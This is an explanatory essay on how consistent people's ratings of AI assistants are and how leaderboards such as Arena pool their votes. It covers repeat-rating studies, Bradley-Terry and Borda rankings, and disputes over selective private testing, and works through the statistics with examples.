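Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in two existing collections of ratings. In PRISM, people rated responses from language models. In *PluriHarms* (2026), they rated how harmful prompts were, without seeing any responses. Both used 100-point scales. The researchers used a program to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

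By this definition, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. The median rater was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

These rates don't measure wavering very well. In 71 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, the two responses weren't identical, so the person may have liked one more than the other. The PRISM rate also rose to 55% when the researchers searched a much larger pool at the same level of similarity, so it depends heavily on which pairs they include. The harm ratings came from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers expected different scores on four of them. The three pairs that asked for the same thing in different words produced only about a third of the 240 inconsistencies.

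Those three pairs are a better test of how rewording affects scores. People's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded version. But raters scored the first version 15 points higher on average, so they may have seen a real difference that the researchers missed.

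#### Four types of response

For a stricter test, the researchers kept only the inconsistent PRISM pairs in which the same person had rated the same response, from the same model, to the same prompt. This left 44 cases, with an average gap of 35 points. They sorted the cases into four types.

| Type | What it means | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference but has to give a score | 25 | A reply to "Hello" that offered help, which one person rated 10, 50 and 100 |
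| Constructed preference | The person forms an opinion on the spot, and it depends on what comes to mind | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | The person misunderstood the task or didn't read carefully | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real view that hasn't settled | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 |

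Ghafouri and colleagues chose these 44 cases because they were inconsistent, so the 57% they called non-attitudes can't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. The sorting also relied on the researchers' judgement. They were more likely to call a case a non-attitude if they couldn't imagine anyone having a preference about the content. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges ended up in that category, which is almost true by definition. A person might also rate a plain greeting 10 after reading several lively ones and 100 after reading several rude ones.

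The types are still useful because they call for different remedies. The researchers suggest discarding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, asking better questions where people construct preferences, and fixing the test where people misunderstand it. In a study of individual fit, a non-attitude is also informative. If Marta doesn't care how an assistant says hello, greetings should play no part in choosing one for her. The test needs a "no preference" option so she can say so.

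#### The 18.6% result

The paper also reports that leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This sounds like evidence that unstable preferences distort the results, but the researchers didn't use repeats to identify those raters. For each rater and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, they calculated

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{variance expected for a random set of the rater's scores}}$$

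Prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in harmfulness, so someone who gives 10 to a mild question about privacy and 90 to a request for help with stalking gets a high ratio for noticing the difference. On average, raters with low ratios gave harm scores 13 points higher than raters with high ratios. The majority verdict therefore depends on who is rating, but we can't tell from the ratio whether high-ratio raters were inconsistent or made finer distinctions.

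A simulation in the paper's appendix, which repeatedly drew five raters at a time, is consistent with this. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the low-ratio half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the high-ratio half changed it on 11. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce better models. They found that age, education, politics and psychological traits predicted almost nothing about a rater's ratio, so a tester could not have screened out inconsistent raters in advance.

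### Ten people, three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a direct test of whether people's preferences between responses last. Participants compared two answers to each question from their ChatGPT history, one that drew on stored facts about them and one that didn't. They could rate either answer much better or slightly better, or rate the two about the same. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

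They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They did so in 34 of 46 cases (74%) when they had originally called it much better, and in 17 of 29 (59%) when they had called it slightly better.

With so few comparisons, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%, and the range is wider if the ten people differed much in consistency. The gap of 15 percentage points between strong and slight preferences has a standard error of 11, so it could be due to chance, although it is in the expected direction. The researchers picked pairs whose answers differed substantially, so near-identical texts are unlikely to explain the mismatches.

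Ties might explain many of the mismatches. If someone preferred a response on the first day and found the two "about the same" on the second, the study counted a mismatch. In the main data, 148 of 821 judgments (18%) were ties. If ties were equally common on the second day, they would account for more than half of the mismatches, and the two choices would match in 83% of the cases where people picked a response on both days. Similarly, when Casu and colleagues compared different people's choices, 63% of the disagreements were between a tie and a definite preference. A tester should therefore count reversals and ties separately.

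#### More stable choices about kidneys

People can be much more consistent when the choice is simpler. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of two studies, six scenarios appeared twice in every session, with the patients' sides and the order of the details shuffled. Of the 82 participants, the analysis included the 52 who gave at least 300 answers.

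On three scenarios where nearly everyone agreed, people made their own most frequent choice at least 99% of the time. On three scenarios that divided people, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. The 68% is the chance that two choices match, so it isn't directly comparable with these figures. Someone who picks the same patient 87% of the time will give matching answers on two occasions $0.87^2 + 0.13^2 = 77\%$ of the time. Some people never changed their minds and others were close to guessing, and this variation raises the average chance of a match to about 80%.

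The kidney study had no "about the same" option, and it described each patient in a few short facts instead of several hundred words. It also lost many of its less persistent participants. Any of these could explain why its figure is higher than 68%.

Carelessness doesn't seem to have caused the reversals. People took longer over choices that went against their usual answer (on one scenario, 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1). They also reversed themselves more often when, by their own standards, the two patients were nearly equal. Boerstler and colleagues estimated those standards from each person's other choices.

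The study also compared people's consistency with their agreement with others. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session. Two models of the same person from different sessions matched on 80% of possible cases, while models of two different people matched on 73%. The true gap is probably larger, because the same-person comparison used models fitted to one session each, while the comparison between people used models fitted to all of each person's sessions. The comparison matters for individual fit because, if Marta agrees with her past self no more often than with Daniel, a personal recommendation can't be expected to beat one based on the average user.

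### How far to trust one choice

Suppose Marta has a stable preference between two responses, and each of her choices matches it with probability $p$. Two of her choices agree if both match the preference or if both go against it. The probability of agreement $A$ is therefore

$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

For $A = 0.68$, the square root is 0.6 and $p$ is 0.8. One choice in five is wrong, in the sense that it goes against her stable preference. If she chooses three times and the tester takes the majority, the result is right with probability

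$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 0.512 + 0.384 \approx 0.90$$

With five choices it is right 94% of the time.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally likely on every pair. If Marta remembers her first choice and repeats it to be consistent, her errors are no longer independent and her choices look more trustworthy than they are.

Errors are also unlikely to be equally common on every pair. At the opposite extreme, she might have firm preferences on 36% of the pairs and guess on the rest, which gives the same agreement: $0.36 + 0.64/2 = 0.68$. Asking three times would then be wasted effort, because she has no preference on the pairs where she guesses. Three sittings can't distinguish the two cases, since all three choices would match on 52% of pairs in both. With four sittings, her choices would split evenly on 15% of pairs if errors were equally likely on every pair, and on 24%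 if she was guessing on some. The kidney results suggest the truth is somewhere in between, with most errors on close calls, where a wrong choice also matters less.

The same arithmetic corrects a comparison in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Its model predicted people's strong preferences with 72.8% accuracy, which the paper describes as approaching the 73.9% agreement on the repeats. But a predictor can be more accurate than that agreement rate. An error in either of two repeated choices can make them disagree. A predictor that always chose the person's stable preference would miss only when the one choice it had to predict was wrong. With $A = 0.739$, it would be right about 85% of the time.

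In the small design described earlier, with six hidden duplicates for each of 60 users, the 360 repeats would give an estimate of average agreement with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. Marta's six repeats are too few to estimate her own agreement that precisely. Someone who guesses every time has an 11% chance of matching on at least five of the six, and someone with a true agreement of 68% has only a 38% chance. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person to estimate individual consistency.

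### How many measurements are enough

If the reliability of one measurement is $\rho$, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of $n$ measurements:

$$\rho_n = \frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = \frac{\rho_n(1-\rho)}{\rho(1-\rho_n)}$$

Raising the reliability from 0.25 to 0.80 takes $(0.80 \times 0.75)/(0.25 \times 0.20) = 12$ measurements. At a reliability of 0.25, the error variance is three times the variance of the real differences. Averaging 12 measurements cuts it to a quarter of that variance, so the reliability becomes $1/(1+0.25) = 0.80$. The first few measurements help most. Three give a reliability of 0.50 and six give 0.67, but even 24 give only 0.89.

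The formula works for choices too. If Marta's stable preferences favour each of two assistants equally often, 68% agreement corresponds to a correlation of $2 \times 0.68 - 1 = 0.36$ between her choices on the two occasions. Raising the correlation to 0.80 takes about seven choices per pair. She would soon recognise a pair that appeared seven times, so the tester should use new prompts if they want to learn which assistant she prefers in general. Differences between prompts then become part of the error. The formula is also accurate only if every measurement is equally good, which is no longer true once she is tired or bored.

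#### A reliable average of people who disagree

The measurements can also come from different people, which is how a panel of tasters who barely agree can produce a reliable average. In *TASTEBENCH*, Thomas, Patnaik and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 21,000 evaluations of 215 plant-based foods, in which untrained consumers rated how similar each food was to the animal product it imitated. The tasters agreed very little with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.077. When two products were compared, the median taster put them in the same order as the rest of the panel 65% of the time, and at least a quarter of tasters did no better than guessing. Yet the panel's average ranking had a split-half reliability of 0.825, a measure of how well the results from one half of a panel match those from the other half.

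The Spearman-Brown formula shows that these numbers are compatible. If 0.077 is treated as the reliability of one person's rating, an average over 50 people should have a reliability of

$$\frac{50 \times 0.077}{1 + 49 \times 0.077} \approx 0.81$$

and an average over 100 people should reach 0.89. Each product had at least 100 ratings.

The panel average is highly reliable, but that reliability is very little evidence about any one taster. The low alpha does not show why the tasters disagreed. Each might have had a firm but unusual idea of what chicken tastes like, or might have given a different answer the next day, and the panel average could be equally reliable in either case. Only repeated ratings by the same person can separate the two explanations. The tasters also rated similarity, not liking, and people would probably differ even more in what they like.

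### When tastes really change

A mismatch between two sessions might also mean that the person's taste has changed. Food companies run home-use tests partly for this reason. In a brief tasting, people judge only a few mouthfuls, and a very sweet drink may be delightful for two sips but sickly by the end of the bottle. At home, people finish the bottle and have another the next day. Some get bored and want something different. Others become habituated, meaning they respond less to a particular quality the more often they encounter it.

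People could tire of an assistant's jokes in the same way. In the four-week experiment by Kirk and colleagues, people at first found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones, but most of that lead disappeared. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19. Over the 19 sessions after the first, these changes account for 6.8 of the seven points by which the lead shrank. People seem to have tired of the warmth and got used to the formality. Boredom with the daily chats can't be the whole explanation, because it should have lowered the ratings of the cold versions too.

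Warmth did not affect ratings of helpfulness. Over the month, these ratings declined in conversations about emotional and personal matters by 0.28 points per session relative to conversations about politics, so first impressions may last longer for some tasks than for others.

Tracking how often a person returns to an assistant is a poor substitute for asking whether they like it. Kirk and colleagues tracked how much people liked their assistant, and used their sadness when conversations ended as a sign of wanting more. For 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell. A company that looked only at usage might count these people as well served.

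Each participant in the experiment used only one version, so the results show how average ratings changed, but not whether anyone who preferred the warm version at first would have preferred the cold one a month later. To find that out, each user would have to use both versions, for example for two weeks each, with half starting on the warm one and half on the cold one. They would compare the two at the beginning and again at the end. The developer would have to keep both versions unchanged throughout, because the effect of an update could be mistaken for a change in taste.

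The tester would also need to repeat comparisons a few days apart, to learn how many mismatches to expect from noise alone. Suppose two choices a few days apart match 68% of the time, and 10% of underlying preferences reverse over a month. Agreement after a month would then be $0.9 \times 0.68 + 0.1 \times 0.32 = 64\%$. Detecting a drop that small would take roughly 1,400 repeats at each interval. Changes in the same direction are easier to detect, since noise alone should not make most users drift towards the same assistant. For one user, the clearest sign of a real change would be a preference that moves one way over several weeks and stays there after a break from both assistants. If the old preference returns after the break, the user was probably bored.

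## When one ranking for everyone misleads

Even when everyone's preferences are firm and lasting, combining them into one ranking can hide which assistant suits whom. Suppose a hundred people rate three assistants, A, B and C, out of ten. Sixty give A 8, B 6.5 and C 3, and the other forty give A 3, B 6.5 and C 8.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from each of the sixty | 8 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Rating from each of the forty | 3 | 6.5 | 8 |
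| Mean rating | 6.0 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Average share of votes against the other two | 60% | 50% | 40% |

B has the highest mean rating, although it is nobody's favourite. A wins the pairwise votes, because 60% of people choose it over B and 60% choose it over C. If each person used their own favourite, everyone would rate their assistant 8.

The two methods disagree because a mean reflects how strongly people feel, while a vote counts everyone equally. If everyone switched from B to A, sixty people would gain 1.5 points each and forty would lose 3.5. But a mean makes sense only if a 3 from one person expresses as much dislike as a 3 from another, and a tester can't check this with reference samples, because none exist for liking. An employer who must buy one assistant for all hundred might sensibly pick B. Someone choosing an assistant for herself can't use either ranking until she knows which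 group she belongs to.

### What a pooled score estimates

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every voter has the same chance of choosing one assistant over a given rival. The example violates this assumption, since the sixty always choose A over B and the forty never do. Fitting the model to their votes still produces a strength for each of the three assistants.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked this out for any mixture of voters. They call anything that influences a judgment but is missing from the data "hidden context". The voter's identity is one example. They proved that, with unlimited votes spread evenly over all pairs, the strengths put the options in order of their Borda counts. An option's Borda count is its average probability of winning a vote:

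$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_b p(a,b)$$

Here $m$ is the number of options and $p(a,b)$ is the share of votes that $a$ gets against $b$, with $p(a,a) = 0.5$. A's Borda count is $(0.5+0.6+0.6)/3 = 0.57$, B's is 0.50 and C's is 0.43.

The best-fitting strengths make each assistant's predicted share of wins equal to its actual share. A stronger assistant has a better predicted chance against every opponent, so its actual share must be higher too.

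In the example, the model puts A 47 points above B and B 47 points above C. It predicts that A will win 57% of votes against B and 63% against C, but the true figure is 60% for both. A few hundred votes per pair are too few to reliably detect errors that small. A good fit is therefore poor evidence that voters have the same tastes.

A Borda count also depends on which assistants are being compared. Suppose we add a fourth assistant, D, which the sixty rate 3.5 and the forty rate 5. Everybody prefers B to D, but only the sixty prefer A to D. A's average share of votes against its rivals stays at 60%, while B's rises from 50% to 67%. B now ranks first instead of A, although nobody has changed their opinion of either.

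Votes don't record how strongly people prefer one option to another. If the forty had given A a 6 instead of a 3, they would have cast the same votes, but A would have had the highest mean rating, 7.2. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of the mean ratings from votes, however many there are. The order from the votes does match the order of the mean ratings if people's departures from an option's average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. The example breaks that condition because everyone agrees about B, while people differ by five points about A.

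Their example is an assistant that helps American students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families. Most users come from richer families and vote for other content, so the assistant learns to leave the grant out. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but low-income students may not find out how to pay for college.

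### Personal rankings from Arena votes

Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, tried to measure how far individuals' rankings differ from the ranking based on everybody's votes. They used public Arena votes on 20 models from 2023 and kept the 115 users, out of 13,383, who had cast at least 25 votes. They ranked the models for each user from that user's votes alone, then calculated the Spearman correlation between that ranking and the overall one, leaving out any model the user had never judged.

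They made each personal ranking twice, once with Bradley-Terry and once with Elo, a rating system from chess. Under Elo every model starts with 1000 points. Before a vote, the leaderboard formula turns the gap between two ratings into an expected score $E_a$ for model $a$. If $a$ wins, its rating changes to

$$R_a + K(1 - E_a)$$

and the loser gives up the same number of points. With $K = 32$, beating an equally rated model earns 16 points, and beating one rated 100 points higher earns about 20. Bradley-Terry fits all the votes at once, whereas Elo takes them one at a time, so the same votes in a different order give slightly different ratings.

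The average correlation between a user's own ranking and the global ranking was 0.43 under Elo and 0.04 under Bradley-Terry. The Bradley-Terry correlation was below 0.1 for 57% of users. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading" for choosing a model.

#### What noise would do on its own

A user who casts 25 votes sees 50 responses, so each of the 20 models appears 2.5 times on average, and the user judges at most 25 of the 190 possible pairs. Even if this person agreed completely with the global order, a ranking built from so few votes would match that order poorly.

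The attenuation formula shows how poorly. If two sets of measurements have reliabilities $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_2}$$

Errors add to the variation in each set of scores but not to the variation they share, so they pull the correlation towards zero. Suppose the reliability is 0.25 for the personal ranking and 0.95 for the global one. A person who fully shares the global order would then show a correlation of $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.95} \approx 0.49$, and the Elo result of 0.43 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.88.

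The 0.25 is an assumption, but a rough calculation suggests it is reasonable for the least active users. Suppose the models' true strengths have a standard deviation of 150 points, or 0.86 logits, which is a variance of about 0.75. The error variance of a model's estimated strength is roughly $1/(0.2n)$, where $n$ is the number of votes the model has appeared in. For 2.5 appearances, the error variance is 2 and the reliability is $0.75/(0.75 + 2) = 0.27$.

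The average user in the study submitted 59 queries, which gives about six appearances per model and a reliability of 0.47. At that reliability, someone who fully shared the global order would show a correlation of 0.67, so the observed 0.43 would imply a true correlation of about 0.64, which is substantial disagreement. The Elo result could therefore reflect anything from mild to considerable differences in taste. The paper's confidence intervals can't narrow that range because they describe the average over users, not the precision of any one user's ranking.

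#### Why the Bradley-Terry figure is so low

Sparse votes are a particular problem for Bradley-Terry. If a model has won every vote, raising its estimated strength always improves the fit, so the best estimate is infinite. If it has lost every vote, the best estimate is negative infinity. Suppose ten models appear twice and ten appear three times, in evenly matched contests without ties. A model that appears twice has a one in two chance of all wins or all losses, and a model that appears three times has a one in four chance. About seven or eight of the 20 models would have no finite estimate, and where the software places them would depend on when it stops searching.

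The votes can also fall into separate groups. If Marta has compared A with B and C with D, her votes don't show whether A is better than C.

Even a pooled ranking can be unreliable when some models have many more comparisons than others. University of Michigan Engineering (2025) reports that researchers tested rating systems on two collections of crowdsourced votes, checking each system's ranking against held-back votes. Glicko, a system used in e-sports, was the most consistent when the data were uneven, while Bradley-Terry was accurate only when models had similar numbers of comparisons.

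Gârbacea and colleagues explain the gap between 0.43 and 0.04 differently. They suggest that Bradley-Terry is more sensitive to individual taste, and that Elo smooths each user's ratings towards the aggregate. But they calculate each user's Elo ratings from that user's votes alone. Elo keeps the ratings close to 1000, which pulls the models towards each other, not towards the global order. The 0.43 must therefore come mostly from the users' own choices, which were also used to calculate the Bradley-Terry rankings. If those choices agree moderately with the global order, Bradley-Terry has probably failed to capture that agreement.

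Infinite strengths may not explain the whole loss, because a model that won all its contests would still end up near the top. Someone would have to rerun the code to find out what else went wrong.

The lowest Bradley-Terry correlation was −0.55, and the paper presents users like this as people the global ranking would mislead. Correlations for random orderings of 20 models have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{19} = 0.23$, so the lowest among 115 random orderings would typically also be around −0.55.

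The researchers also predicted personal ratings from the topics and writing style of each user's prompts. For Elo, the average error was 35% lower than when they predicted the same average ratings for everybody. But they tested this on only 18 users and chose the predictor's design by its performance on the same users, so the 35% figure probably overstates the improvement.

#### A simulation that would settle it

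The study shows that some individual rankings look very different from the pooled one, but it doesn't show how much of the difference is due to taste. A simulation could show this by keeping the exact pairs that each of the 115 users saw and replacing their votes with random draws from the global Bradley-Terry probabilities, so that no simulated user has personal tastes. An analyst would then run the same Elo and Bradley-Terry code on the simulated votes and repeat the whole process a thousand times.

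If the simulated users average about 0.43 under Elo, noise alone could explain the real result, without differences in taste. If they average 0.65, real users disagree more than noise alone would produce. The analyst could then give each simulated user personal strengths that differ from the global ones, and increase the differences until the average falls to 0.43. The size of the differences at that point would be an estimate of how much people differ.

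Like repeated choices, splitting each real user's votes in half and ranking the models from each half can help separate unusual taste from inconsistent choices. If a user's taste is unusual but consistent, her two rankings would agree with each other but not with the global ranking.

### The case for a common ranking

Nearly everyone notices some differences between assistants. If one model can translate a letter and another writes nonsense, taste hardly matters. A common ranking is also the best available guide for a person who has cast few votes. Suppose an assistant's strength estimated from Marta's votes is higher than its strength on the leaderboard, and such differences have a reliability of 0.25. The best estimate of the assistant's strength for Marta is then a quarter of the way from the leaderboard value to the value from her votes.

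The largest study of group differences found both wide agreement and notable exceptions. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a project of Prolific, which recruits research participants. In the study, 23,404 people in the US and UK compared 28 models. Participants chose their own topics, sent each message to two unnamed models at once, and had to continue the conversation for at least three turns before judging.

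The researchers recruited from 22 groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and politics. They extended Bradley-Terry to allow for ties and for differences between groups. Model $i$'s advantage over model $j$ for a particular person is

$$\eta = (\theta_i - \theta_j) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}(u_i - u_j)$$

where $\theta$ is a strength that applies to everyone and $u$ is the sum of the model's adjustments for the person's age group, ethnicity and politics. The method shrinks these adjustments towards zero unless the data support them, which makes it harder for noise to pass as a group difference.

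Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. It also led on three of the four more specific questions. On the fourth, communication style, the paper lists Gemini first in one place and DeepSeek V3 first in another. Prolific said differences between age groups were "not large enough to fundamentally alter the top-level rankings", as quoted in BGR's *These 7 AI Chatbots Are Better Than ChatGPT, According To Users*.

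That is true of the pooled result, but models' ranks varied by age. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age, but fifth among Americans over 55 and tenth among Britons over 55. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Petrova and colleagues themselves argue that one leaderboard is not enough.

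Rank shifts can exaggerate differences. Many of the lower models were too close to separate, so a tiny change in strength could move them several places. Group averages can also hide differences between individuals. If A's sixty supporters and C's forty were spread evenly over every age group, each group would produce the same ranking, and that ranking would serve forty people badly. Small differences between groups are therefore weak evidence that individuals want the same thing.

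A single ranking for everyone is easiest to defend for accuracy and safety, where people's tastes shouldn't count, but ordinary conversations are a poor way to measure these. When HUMAINE participants compared models on trust, ethics and safety, 65% of the answers were ties, compared with 10% when they chose an overall winner.

### Adjusting for style, task and group

Leaderboard operators have tried several remedies. In 2024 LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran Arena, introduced style control, which adjusts for a response's length and for its numbers of headers, bold phrases and list items. Analysts can do this by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

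$$\ln\frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = \beta_i - \beta_j + \sum_k \gamma_k(s_{ik} - s_{jk})$$

Here $\beta$ is a model's strength in logits, $s_{ik}$ is the amount of style feature $k$ in model $i$'s response, and $\gamma_k$ measures how much voters like that feature. If voters reward length, the $\gamma$ term accounts for part of a wordy assistant's success, which lowers its $\beta$.

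Style control helps someone who wants to know which assistant would win if all of them wrote at the same length. It is less useful for individual fit, because Marta and Daniel choose partly on length. It also uses one $\gamma$ for everybody, so if Marta dislikes length as much as Daniel likes it, length appears not to matter. The effect of style also varies with the task. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in August 2025 the company found different effects in its search arena and went back to the plain model there.

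Arena also publishes boards for particular kinds of prompt. In November 2025 it added eight occupational boards, including one for legal and government questions, and an Expert board based on the 5.5% of prompts that showed the most depth and specificity. According to Arena, a category board applies the usual ranking method to the conversations in that category. Contrary Research describes a system called Prompt-to-Leaderboard that predicts a separate ranking for each prompt.

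These tools would help Marta if her difficulty is that tenancy law differs from the average Arena topic. They would not help much if she and Daniel want different answers to the same legal question, because each board still pools everyone who asked about law. Demographic breakdowns like HUMAINE's divide people, but only by characteristics the researchers recorded.

Another approach is to measure how much a single score leaves out. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that give each response a range of possible values instead of one. They then calculated

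$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the average values}}{\text{variance of the average values} + \text{average variance within the ranges}}$$

This measure is closely related to reliability. One version of their method gave an $r^2$ of 0.89 on votes about helpfulness and 0.77 on votes about harmlessness. When they mixed the two sets without labels, $r^2$ fell to 0.53, correctly indicating that the votes followed more than one standard. A leaderboard operator could use a similar measure as a warning, although a low value could come from wavering voters as well as from voters who disagree with each other.

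### Selection before release

All these adjustments assume that the models on the leaderboard got there fairly. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) challenged this in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They examined two million Arena contests involving 243 models and found that some developers tested many private versions of a model and published the score of only one. Meta had 27 private versions on Arena shortly before it released Llama 4.

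The best of several scores tends to be too high, even if all the versions are equally good, because the developer picks the luckiest. The researchers showed this by submitting two identical copies of a model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models scored in between.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the two scores were within each other's margins of error. It also disputes the paper's simulation, in which testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. It points out that the size of that gain depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose. (The paper is inconsistent about the gain, giving about 50 points for 20 versions elsewhere.) LMArena puts the true effect at around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as new votes arrive.

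With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points. Through luck alone, the highest-scoring of 50 equally good versions will be about 2.25 standard errors too high on average. That is 14 points, close to LMArena's figure. With 1,000 votes, the standard error is 11 points, and the highest-scoring of 27 such versions would gain about 22 points. In November, first and seventh place were 24 points apart, according to IT之家.

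New votes correct for luck, but they don't remove the advantage of choosing among versions that really differ. LMArena sees this as a benefit, because developers find out which version people prefer. The benefit is less certain for individual fit. A developer who picks the version that wins the most Arena votes is choosing for the average voter, and may discard the one Marta would have liked best. The version on the leaderboard can also be very different from the one people can use, as with the unusually verbose Llama 4 Maverick that ran on Arena.

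Developers can also use Arena data to adapt their models to Arena's voters. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in their training mixture from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

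Unequal sampling gave some developers more of this data. Individual Google and OpenAI models took part in up to 34% of a day's contests, while no model from Reka, a smaller company, took part in more than 3.3%. Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several critics work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the contests, and Arena sells evaluations to AI developers.

### What Arena reports now

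Arena has adopted some of the critics' suggestions but still allows private testing. Its 30 April policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), lets any developer test several unreleased versions, and Arena shares those results only with the developer. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score. A model appears on the leaderboard only if it is publicly available or soon will be, and has at least 1,000 votes. If it received votes before its release, Arena labels its score "preliminary" until enough new ones arrive. Arena also keeps a public list of models it has retired from voting.

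Since July 2025 the calculation has given less weight to contests that occur often, to offset the unequal sampling. This brings the scores closer to the evenly spread votes in the hidden-context result, but it widens the margins of error. The mix of votes also keeps changing. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons, and these include more coding and longer prompts. Arena found that the new votes favoured the left-hand answer, and also favoured models from the developer whose model had written the earlier replies. It added terms to its statistical model to correct for both biases.

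Arena now gives each model a raw rank, which is its place by score, and a rank spread, which is the range of places it could occupy given the scores' margins of error. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose lowest plausible score is above its highest. Its worst is one plus the number of other models whose highest plausible score is above its lowest. In late November, Gemini 4 Carbon had 1527 points, Gemini 4 Argon 1520 and Gemini 4 Neon 1513. If every margin were ±5, Carbon could be as low as 1522 and Argon as high as 1525, but Neon no higher than 1518, so Carbon's rank spread would be first to second. The models in seventh to tenth place were within two points of each other, so their order means very little.

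Arena also removes votes from people with "statistically anomalous voting patterns", because it considers such votes arbitrary. Removing votes from people who always choose the left-hand answer would improve the data, but the filter could also remove people who consistently disagree with the majority, who are the users a common ranking serves worst. Arena did not explain which patterns count as anomalous when it announced the filter.

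## Mapping preferences from liking alone

A leaderboard ranks every assistant on a single scale, so it can't show that some people want what others avoid. Food researchers study such differences with internal preference mapping, which uses only how much each person liked each product to find the main directions in which people's tastes differ. The psychologist J. Douglas Carroll described the mathematics in 1972, and Greenhoff and MacFie showed food researchers how to apply it in a 1994 chapter.

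### From a table to a map

The analyst starts with a table that has a row for each assistant, a column for each person and a liking score in every cell. Some people give high scores to everything, so the analyst subtracts each person's average from their column. The remaining numbers show how far each person's score for an assistant is above or below their own average.

A computer then applies a singular value decomposition, which rewrites the table as a sum of simple patterns called dimensions. If $X_{ij}$ is person $j$'s centred liking for assistant $i$, then

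$$X_{ij} = \sum_k u_{ik}\, s_k\, v_{jk}$$

Here $u_{ik}$ is the assistant's position on dimension $k$, $v_{jk}$ is how closely the person's likings follow that dimension, and $s_k$ is the dimension's size. The first dimension reproduces as much of the variation in the table as one dimension can, and each later one reproduces as much as possible of what is left. Dimension $k$ accounts for a fraction $s_k^2 / \sum_m s_m^2$ of the variation.

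A map usually shows two dimensions. Each assistant is a point with coordinates $u_{ik}$, and each person is an arrow from the centre with coordinates $a_{jk} = s_k v_{jk}$. Multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results gives back the person's liking, so people prefer the assistants that lie furthest in the direction of their arrow. Two people rank the assistants on the map in the same order if their arrows point the same way, and in reverse order if their arrows point in opposite directions.

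An arrow's length shows how strongly the person's liking varies along the map's dimensions. A short arrow may mean that the person likes every assistant about equally, or that their tastes follow a dimension the map leaves out.

### Six people and three assistants

Suppose three people rate assistants A, B and C 8, 6.5 and 3, and three others rate them 3, 6.5 and 8. Each person's average rating is 5.83. Subtracting it from their ratings gives centred likings of 2.17, 0.67 and −2.83 for the first three people, and −2.83, 0.67 and 2.17 for the others.

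| | Each of A's supporters | Each of C's supporters |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.17 | −2.83 |
| B | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| C | −2.83 | 2.17 |

The squares of each person's three numbers add up to 13.17, so the total for six people is 79. The decomposition divides that total between two dimensions. The first separates A from C and accounts for 75 of the 79, or 95%. The second separates B from both A and C and accounts for the remaining 4, or 5%. The map has these coordinates.

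| | A against C | B against the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 0.71 | −0.41 |
| Assistant B | 0 | 0.82 |
| Assistant C | −0.71 | −0.41 |
| Arrow of each of A's supporters | 3.54 | 0.82 |
| Arrow of each of C's supporters | −3.54 | 0.82 |

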